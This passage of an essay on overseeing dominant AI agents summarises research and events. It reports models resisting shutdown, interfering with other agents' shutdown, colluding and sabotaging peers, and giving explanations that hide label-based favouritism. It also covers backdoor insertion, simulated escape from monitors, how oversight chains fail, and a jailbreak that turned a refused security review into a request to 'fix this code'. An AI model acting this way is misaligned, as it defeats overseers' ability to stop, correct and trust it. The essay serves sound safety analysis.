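The last remedy lets agents act immediately but delays when their actions become final. If a marketplace holds every payment for 48 hours, the leader can't reinvest what it earns. Assuming its rivals' total holdings stay the same, it earns 2.4 times its starting holdings in those 48 hours, compared with about ten times if it could reinvest. Its share is then 46%, including the money it can't yet spend. If the review goes against the leader, the marketplace can return that money, which brings the leader's share back to 20%.

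Honest agents would have to wait for their money too. A small seller that needs each day's income to buy the next day's stock would be hurt more than a leader with savings, so long holds could protect the leader. The marketplace could reduce this problem by holding only large payments, or only payments to agents that are growing unusually fast.

Financial exchanges already reverse some trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. In March 2020, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began. But the final report on the flash crash warns that traders may be less willing to buy or sell if they don't know which trades will stand. That reluctance can prolong a panic, because buyers help to end it. Clear rules published beforehand would reduce the uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled.

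Reversing a change can also go wrong. Knight's technicians went back to an earlier version of the software without knowing that version was the problem. To undo an agent's work, an overseer needs a record of a state known to be safe and a correct diagnosis of what changed. Pausing an agent doesn't require that diagnosis.

Many actions can't be reversed. A marketplace can return a payment, but it can't make a competitor forget a trade secret or reopen a shop that closed because the leader undercut it. In such cases, people need a substitute that can take over while they repair the damage. In discussing cyberattacks on banks, Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to provide another's basic services, as Ukraine arranged in 2022, and whether important firms should be able to rebuild their main systems from scratch. A city that kept its old delivery system working could halt a dominant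 delivery agent for a week without leaving anyone short of food.

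## Can weaker overseers watch stronger agents?

People can't review ten actions a second, so other AI systems will have to do most of the watching. Those overseers will often be less capable than the agents they watch. Running the best model on every action is expensive, and if the best model is the one people are worried about, no stronger model exists to check it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, typically the weaker model, which tries to catch or stop the other player, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard.

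### Scores for guarding and evading

Each model gets two Elo scores, one for playing Guard and one for playing Houdini. Elo scores come from chess, and only the differences between them matter. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, one 400 points behind wins about 9%, and one 800 points behind wins about 1%.

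These scores measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat at first, because the weakest models can't play it at all. Above a general ability of g₁, skill would rise steadily:

game score = lowest score + α × (g − g₁)

Here *g* is the model's general ability, and α is the number of points of skill in the game that the model gains for each point of general ability. Above a second threshold, g₂, skill would level off again because the model already plays as well as anyone can.

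A test of this used a simple version of the game Nim. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by leaving totals of 1, 6, 11 and 16. Language models wrote programs to play it. The results showed both plateaus, and the strongest models found the winning strategy.

The upper plateau is encouraging for some kinds of oversight. For example, adding up each owner's share of computing power takes little intelligence, so a weak overseer with accurate records can do it as well as a strong one.

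On harder tasks, the Guard's success rate at a 400-point gap in general ability can be far above or below 9%, depending on how much each general point adds to the Houdini's skill at evasion. Suppose that the two are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and the Houdini then gains 400 general points. The Guard wins 9% of the time if each of those points adds one point to the Houdini's evasion skill, half the time if they add nothing, and 1% of the time if each adds two.

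### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games that resemble real oversight more closely:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the Guards, try to work out which sixth player is secretly eliminating them. Both sides got better with general ability, but the villagers improved faster.
- **Debate.** Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard picks one. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On one set of yes-or-no questions, though, ability made little difference to either side.
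- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini changes a program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong answer to one chosen input. The Guard then inspects the code. General ability helped the Houdinis much more than the Guards.
- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to contain it. A third model, the narrator, decides what happens. Monitors improved with general ability and escapers mostly didn't.

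The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it looks because smarter Houdinis were better at making working backdoors but no better at hiding them. Their advantage should therefore shrink once nearly every model can make a working backdoor, unless later models also learn to hide them. The Wargames result provides limited reassurance, since models of all abilities tried similar strategies, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out.

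### Nested oversight

When an agent is much stronger than its human overseers, people could use a chain of models to oversee it. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and checks one that is stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, because every step must succeed.

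Let *G* be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final agent, and *D* the gap between the first overseer's guarding score and the final agent's evading score. If each general point adds one point to both skills, the chance that *n* equal steps all succeed is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

In one of the paper's examples, *G* is 500 and *D* is 300. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each overseer faces a model only 250 general points stronger, so each step succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 16%.

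The difference *G* − *D* is the overseer's head start, meaning how far ahead it would be against an agent of equal general ability. In the example, this is 200 points. Keeping *G* at 500 and changing the head start gives:

| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 200 points | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| 500 points | 50% | 65% | 66% |

Nesting therefore improves oversight when the task already favours the overseer, and otherwise worsens it. People would do better to change the task first, for instance by requiring agents to explain their code or use simpler contracts.

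Engels and colleagues estimated the best possible success rates for an agent with 400 more points of general ability than the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed between two sides would also be right half the time. Wargames has the lowest because the escapers won so often to begin with, even though monitors improved faster than escapers did. All four rates fall further as the gap between overseer and agent grows. They are also far too low for a system that has to work repeatedly. Even an overseer that succeeded 99% of the time would have only a 50% chance of getting through 69 rounds without a failure.

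### From games to agent populations

These percentages are rough at best. Nearly all the models tested were within about 275 points of each other, so the figures for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The researchers prompted models to deceive but didn't train them to, so the results may understate what a determined agent could do. They also estimated results for a whole chain of overseers by multiplying the results of separate steps, without running the chain. This assumes that a mistake at one step has no effect on the next.

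A real population also contains many agents at once, which can help either the overseer or the agents. If an overseer has only a 9% chance of catching each member of a group of 25, and those chances are independent, it has a 91% chance of catching at least one, which may be enough to expose the group. But if one success is enough to cause serious harm, having more agents makes that harm more likely. If 700 agents, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, each try once, an overseer that blocks 99% of attempts will still let about seven through.

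### Results from 2026

Newer tests mostly support the basic relation. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents tried to complete a secret side task while a monitor watched. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of their abilities predicted well how often the agent completed the side task undetected. *Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control* gives models separate Elo scores for monitoring and attacking. It found that which side improves faster may depend on how much effort goes into the prompts, though its estimates are very uncertain.

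However, how well an overseer does depends on more than its general ability. *ReplayRCA* (2026) compared five models that supervised other agents live and stepped in when a task seemed to be going wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. They wrote roughly six and nine times as much as Sol at each check, respectively, so a weaker overseer may partly make up for the gap by thinking longer. But most of the differences between the five models weren't statistically significant, and noticing that an agent is failing is easier than catching one that is hiding something.

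It also matters what the overseer can see and whether it knows what to look for. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine somewhat older models whether an assistant had given a customer someone else's personal data. If the monitor sees only one conversation, its accuracy (averaged over clean and leaking cases) can be at most

½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the records of clean and leaking conversations are. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. When a leaked address looks just like the customer's own, TV is 0 and no monitor can beat a coin toss, however intelligent it is.

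At the other extreme, the assistant might give a blood type as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak, while the models caught 61% on average. In a follow-up test, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 59% to 84%. Xu found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it missed leaks, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. For an agent marketplace, this suggests turning known warning signs into explicit checks before paying for a smarter overseer.

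A strong critic can also help a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so overseers could skip the rest of the debate.

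In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. So even with debate, the overseer still needs a strong and honest agent on its side. A critic might side with the agent it is supposed to criticise.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as AI judges. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, and about half began with a false belief about it. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't help. The AI judges were much more accurate at the start, but debate improved their accuracy less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85%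 to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### When overseers share a blind spot

An obvious remedy for one unreliable overseer is to use several. This works well if they make different mistakes, but AI models often make the same ones. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have missed fewer than one. Even unanimous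 verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

Using better models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. But choosing different developers may not help much among the most capable models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

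Suppose an overseer misses 10% of violations, and a marketplace adds a second that is equally good. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.56, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.06

or 6%. A much weaker second overseer could do better if it made different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, which were wrong about a third of the time. If the second overseer misses 34% of violations but has this lower correlation with the first, both miss only about 4.4%. The marketplace would pay for this in false alarms, since a model that is so often wrong would also flag many harmless agents.

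A majority vote would avoid some of those false alarms, but it could also let weak judges outvote a strong one that was right. Hossain and colleagues ran two tests comparing a mixed panel of eleven models with the three leading models alone. The mixed panel was more accurate in one test and slightly less accurate in the other. The researchers recommend using a small set of cases with known answers to find mistakes the judges share and to choose a voting rule. An agent marketplace could do this by planting violations among ordinary transactions. But the people who design the planted cases shouldn't rely on AI judges to approve them. Two leading models approved an early version of Xu's test, and both missed a bias that invalidated three of its findings.

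Human panels may usefully supplement AI overseers. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, a confidence-weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46% to 65%, while no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. People were less accurate than the AI judges overall and are too slow to check everything, but they could review a random sample of the cases on which all the AI overseers agree, where a shared mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

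## Will agents accept limits on themselves and on each other?

An overseer that detects a dominant agent still has to limit it, which is much easier if the agent cooperates. Using rivals to restrain a leader takes even more cooperation, because the rivals have to accept limits on themselves and also help enforce limits on another agent.

### Why an unsure agent would defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2017 to show why an agent might let people switch it off. In the game, an agent and a person get the same payoff, so the agent wants whatever is good for the person. The agent is considering an action but doesn't know whether the person would want it. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

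Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 if the person knows which case it is, because they will approve the good action and block the bad one.

The agent waits because the person knows something it doesn't. It would still wait if the person made the wrong decision up to about 43% of the time.

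A more confident agent has less to gain from waiting for a person to decide. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting for a perfectly informed person is worth 9.5. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth only 8.45, so the agent acts. Even with a perfectly informed person, it would act if the delay reduced the value of waiting by more than 1, which is quite likely in a fast market.

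There is a neat general version of this in Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β measures how erratically the person decides. Above this range the agent acts, and below it the agent switches itself off. An agent that is twice as unsure waits over a range four times as wide. Very capable agents may be surer of their estimates, in which case the incentive to wait is weakest in the agents that people most need to be able to stop.

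All of this assumes that the agent shares the person's goals. An agent whose only aim is a larger market share gains nothing by asking permission.

### How two deferential agents can become defiant

Agrawal and colleagues extend the game to several agents, which simultaneously choose whether to act, wait or switch off. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are off. For groups, their definition uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which some agent does better by not waiting.

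In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. The payoffs, with the first system's listed first, are:

| | Second acts | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each system would wait if the other were off, because waiting gives it 5 and acting gives it 4. If both wait, diplomats can coordinate a response and each side gets 6. But if one system expects the other to act, it does better by acting too, which gives it 3 instead of 2. Both acting is therefore also an equilibrium, even though each side gets half as much as it would if both waited.

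The equilibrium they reach depends on trust. If a system expects the other to act with probability *p*, acting is worth 4 − p and waiting is worth 6 − 4p, so it waits as long as *p* is below two-thirds. A fine of slightly more than 1 for acting without approval would make waiting the best choice whatever the other system did, but someone would have to be able to collect the fine from both countries.

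Those countries are rivals, but the same thing can happen when everybody is on the same side. In the paper's main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can stop either. An agent can bypass the manager by launching its campaign directly. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the firm earns 40% of what the first would have made alone plus 60% of what the second would have.

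All three parties receive whatever the firm earns. But each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true figures but makes some mistakes (β = 1). The agents then expect these payoffs:

| | Second launches | Second waits | Second is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
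| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if it were the only one, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. With two agents, the only equilibrium is for both to launch. Each expects the other's campaign to lose money, and if it waits, the manager could run only that campaign, so it launches its own to prevent this. By their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited.

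The example looks a little contrived, because an estimate of 0.48 is very close to the 0.5 at which each agent would stop waiting even when alone. But under the paper's formulas, if each agent expects its own campaign to earn *m* and the other to lose *m*, both launching is an equilibrium whenever *m* is between 0.3 and 0.5, though both waiting can be one too.

### What restores deference

The presence of other agents doesn't stop an agent from deferring if the agents' payoffs simply add up. Suppose the two campaigns had separate budgets and separate customers, so that running both earned the sum of what each would earn alone. Whatever the second agent did would then add the same amount to all three of the first agent's options, which wouldn't change how they compare. The first agent would therefore wait whenever it would have waited alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds for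 any number of agents, whatever they believe about each other's actions.

Even a small departure from additive payoffs can break the result. Suppose running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 would wait if the other agent didn't launch, but if the other does, its contribution rises to 0.55 and it launches too. Agrawal and colleagues report the same problem with many other ways of combining payoffs. When agents compete for the same customers or computing power, their payoffs are far from additive, since one agent's gain is partly another's loss.

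A manager who never made mistakes would also solve the problem, because waiting would always lead to the best available combination, but a tired reviewer is unlikely to be that reliable. More practically, system designers could keep agents' budgets and tasks separate, make each agent bear the losses it causes others, or reward agents for waiting together.

The model covers only one human overseer and, for most results, two agents. The agents can't talk to each other or learn from each other's actions. Communication could help them agree to wait, but it could also help them mislead one another.

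### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) offers a more encouraging result. It models one agent and one person making a series of decisions together. At each step, the agent either goes ahead or asks. At the same time, the person either trusts the agent or oversees it. The person can correct the agent or shut it down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing.

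Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by going ahead instead of asking at some step, the person can't be worse off as a result. This requires two conditions:

1. The game has a shared score. Whenever either player changes its own behaviour, its payoff changes by exactly as much as the score does.
2. Apart from that score, the person does not benefit from being asked more often.

If going ahead raises the agent's payoff, it must raise the shared score by the same amount. The person's payoff is the shared score plus a part that, by the second condition, doesn't fall when the agent stops asking. So the person's payoff can't fall either.

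The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. These rewards apply only to the choice between asking and going ahead, so the agent's underlying model can stay unchanged.

The researchers tested this in a small grid world where an agent had learned an efficient route before they put lava in three places along it. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the agent asked and the person oversaw in about 28% of steps, down from about half at the start. The share of violations fell from about 15% to zero. The researchers also trained two copies of an open language model on 144 tasks with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. Violations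 also fell in these tasks, though a model played the person.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the two players' interests differ. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ at every step, and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, the person can lose up to

4κ / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 40. The penalty for stepping into lava in the grid world was 50, so a small difference in interests could in theory do almost as much damage as a disaster.

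The advertising agents also shared their payoffs with the manager, so shared rewards alone can't explain why this result is better. The main differences are that the Oversight Game has no second agent to pre-empt, and that its players learn from what happens instead of acting on fixed beliefs. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the designers leave out of the reward. If taking over a market isn't on their list of unsafe actions, an agent could do so without having a reason to ask.

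### How current models respond to a stop

Today's agents don't calculate equilibria before deciding whether to obey, so researchers have to test their behaviour directly. Perez describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message. Meeting a legal duty to keep agents stoppable would therefore require a switch that works without the agent's consent.

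Refusing to stop isn't always wrong, because an agent that stopped for anyone would be an easy target for a competitor. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns ordinary agent tasks into shutdown tests and gives the agent a way to check that the request comes from an authorised operator. This makes it easier to tell resistance from reasonable suspicion. One reason agents gave for carrying on was that they were putting the task first.

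### How agents treat one another

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo tested five models in seven settings for what they call welfare regard, a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another, for the other's own sake. They measured only behaviour that looks like welfare regard, because they couldn't tell what caused the behaviour.

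Claude Opus 4.8 showed such behaviour in 38% of trials on average, and the other four models in 27% to 32%. These averages cover very different settings. In one, an agent had reserved just enough computing time to meet its deadline when a second agent arrived that couldn't start unless the first gave some up. Grok 4.3 was the most willing to give up time. In another, an agent managed a subagent that had received insulting comments on its code from a reviewer. Claude sent comforting messages most often and Grok almost never did. No model filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10% of trials. The computing-time test is more relevant to a marketplace, because an agent gives up very little by sending a kind message.

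Favouritism is the most important finding for plans that rely on rivals. Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. In a test where Claude could share resources with a colleague, only the colleague's label, not its actual model, had a clear effect. Claude shared 51% of the time with a GPT model that the researchers had labelled as Claude, but 15% of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT.

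Claude rarely mentioned the label when explaining itself. In 76% of sessions with a colleague labelled as Claude, it said it shared resources because this was efficient. In 87% of sessions with other labels, it said it kept the resources to focus on its own task. An overseer who read only these explanations could easily miss the bias.

Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether concern for others drove the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR found that those agents were generally inclined to help their peers, but the agents may have thought of the whole group as themselves. Nobody has yet shown that concern for others' welfare makes current models more likely to collude. Most of the tests involved only two agents, and the researchers had to assume that what is good for people is good for models.

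### Agents asked to shut down other agents

Three 2026 studies tested how agents behave when their task could lead to another agent's shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found that all eight models they tested sometimes acted to protect the other model, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* confirmed the general pattern in five of those models. It also tested four models with a human employee at risk of dismissal instead, and found no significant difference between the two cases. Financial Express reports that Knecht, Schaller and colleagues, who tested 17 models, found interference with a shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

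The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. Some of the replication's figures differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, possibly because a company had changed its model in the meantime. Still, the behaviour appeared in models from several companies, and nobody had told the models in Potter's study to protect anyone. In the study by Knecht and colleagues, an explicit instruction not to interfere reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

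The motive is much less clear. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the view that apparent loyalty may just be an imitation of human social behaviour. The comparison with human employees also counts against a special loyalty among AIs, since a model reluctant to get anyone dismissed might behave the same way. But the behaviour is a problem for an overseer trying to stop a dominant agent, whatever the motive.

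These results don't show that an agent could defeat a well-built shutdown mechanism. An agent can interfere during a test only if it has an opportunity to, and an overseer that controls the servers doesn't have to give it one. The results matter most where people would assign one agent to stop another.

### What this means for relying on rivals

The agents in these studies didn't stand to gain customers or money from another agent's shutdown, as a real competitor would, and supporters of rivalry consider that incentive essential. Cassel and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents, which sabotaged one another when their goals conflicted. But when the agents had a private channel, they colluded "almost immediately". Rivals that already fix prices together would have a further reason to protect a leader.

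Models' stated preferences are somewhat reassuring. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) reports a small test, which cost less than $20 to run, in which models generally preferred a world with several powers to one dominated by a single AI and generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs. But some also endorsed sabotage to prevent what they saw as threats from AI. A rival agent with that view might attack the dominant agent without permission, much as the advertising agents launched their campaigns without asking the manager.

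Suppose an overseer needs at least three of a leader's four rivals to help enforce a limit. If each fails to help 8.4% of the time, independently of the others, the overseer gets enough help about 96% of the time. If each fails 38.3% of the time, the overseer's chance drops to about 50%. Nobody knows the real failure rate for competing agents, and it could be much lower when they are rewarded for helping. The chance of getting enough help could also be lower than calculated, because four copies of one model would probably all refuse in the same cases.

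People can design oversight to avoid some of these problems. Since Claude's favouritism depended on the label, an overseer could verify each agent's identity but hide it from the rivals that judge its conduct. Otherwise, a leading agent could get lenient treatment by claiming to belong to the same family as its judges. Knecht and colleagues found more interference when a shutdown was harder to reverse, so rivals may be more willing to help pause an agent than to help delete it permanently.

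Paying rivals for their time would help too. When Claude moderated conversations between agents, it always stepped in against a hostile agent if doing so left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six test conversations, it stepped in less often as the number left unreviewed grew.

It is probably safest to use rival agents for evidence and leave enforcement to something other than a rival. A rival can report that the leader is shutting out competitors, and an ordinary program can then suspend the leader's account on an authorised order. The overseer would still need to check the report, since the rival may have its own reasons for making it. A rival may also have reasons to stay silent, so the overseer can't assume that no report means no problem.

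## Who checks the overseers?

If a program suspends an agent whenever an authorised official orders it to, the official can use that power to weaken the strongest agent, but also to help a favourite, silence a critic or protect an established firm from a newcomer.

### How oversight goes wrong

Owners can capture an overseer without bribing anyone. Auditors who test AI models depend on the developers for continued access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that this puts auditors under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports.

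Large firms can also benefit from strict rules. A $10 million annual licence is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $15 million. Trump adviser David Sacks kept licensing out of the president's June 2026 executive order on AI because he saw it as regulatory capture by the biggest labs, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

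Governments can use oversight to punish companies that defy them. Agents might capture an overseer by supplying most of the evidence it sees. The METR investigators, for example, had to hand much of their reading to AI agents, which would have compromised the investigation if those agents had sided with the ones under investigation. A competitor could also manipulate the people in charge by sending them an alarming report about the dominant agent that they can't evaluate in a day.

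Honest overseers also make mistakes, which can be hard to tell from abuse. Suppose a dangerous agent would cause $10 billion of damage and halting an agent for a week costs $50 million. A halt is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%. An overseer who halts agents that each have a 1% chance of being dangerous will be right to do so, even though it will stop, on average, 99 harmless agents for every dangerous one. One unnecessary halt is therefore weak evidence of abuse, and a corrupt overseer can pass off a malicious halt as caution. The evidence the overseer had and whether it treats similar agents alike are more informative.

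### Guarding the guardians

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom a husband hires to watch his wife. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Economists design rules that give people good incentives, but people can break the rules or bribe whoever enforces them. A second guardian can watch the first, but then somebody has to watch the second, and so on without end.

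Hurwicz's solution doesn't require every guardian to be honest. If those at some higher level won't take bribes, the ones below them have reason to behave because they expect to be caught. This is plausible, but it depends on finding such people and keeping them in place. Guardians could also watch each other in a circle, with a court checking a regulator, a legislature checking the court and voters checking the legislature. A circle has no top level to corrupt, though its members could still collude.

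David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) deals with a monitor who is lazy rather than corrupt. If a worker always behaves, the monitor can report "no violation" every time without looking and still be right. But once the monitor stops looking, the worker has no reason to behave. In Rahman's solution, the employer secretly tells the worker to misbehave now and then, and makes the monitor's pay depend on noticing.

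Suppose checking an agent's trades costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort a day. On a random 5% of days, the marketplace secretly tells the agent to make a harmless forbidden trade, and it fines the reviewer $120 for missing one. A reviewer who never looks loses 0.05 × $120 = $6 a day on average, so looking is cheaper. If τ is the share of days with a test, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of checking, a reviewer who catches every violation by looking will look when

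τF ≥ c

If tests ran on only 1% of days, the fine would have to be at least $500. The marketplace also has to investigate reported violations and fine the reviewer for false alarms. Otherwise, the reviewer could report a violation every day without looking.

But the agent knows which days are tests and could tell the reviewer in exchange for part of the $5 saved. The marketplace can prevent this by planting the trades in the records itself. It can also test for bribery. If half of all bribe offers secretly come from the marketplace, and a reviewer who takes one of those loses a job worth $10,000, a real bribe has to exceed $10,000 to be worth taking.

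Someone still has to run the tests honestly, so the problem of who checks the checker remains. But running the tests is a much smaller job than reviewing every trade, and an outsider can check it, for instance by holding a sealed list of the test dates. The method works best for routine reviews. It is much harder to use on a senior official who makes one emergency decision every few years, since nobody would want to test that official with a fake emergency.

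### The June 2026 directive

The US government made such a decision in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to restrict its two newest models, both released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

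On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that people might be able to get round the safeguards (known as jailbreaking), according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to want the models withdrawn.

Officials called Anthropic the next day. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says the officials asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national could have access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had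 no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

**The government's case.** Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. An official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging. Officials had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

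In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. It argued that withdrawing models on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, and Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

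### How good were the evidence and the legal basis?

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, is the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* includes her account. The researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", and used several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thinks this should never have led to export controls.

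Anthropic later repeated the work with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it fits Moussouris's account and the government has published no technical evidence against it, so Anthropic has the stronger argument on the technical question.

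Mowshowitz calls the jailbreak claim baseless but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when officials asked. He thinks the White House needs this power and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. Officials who hear a credible warning can't always wait for weeks of testing.

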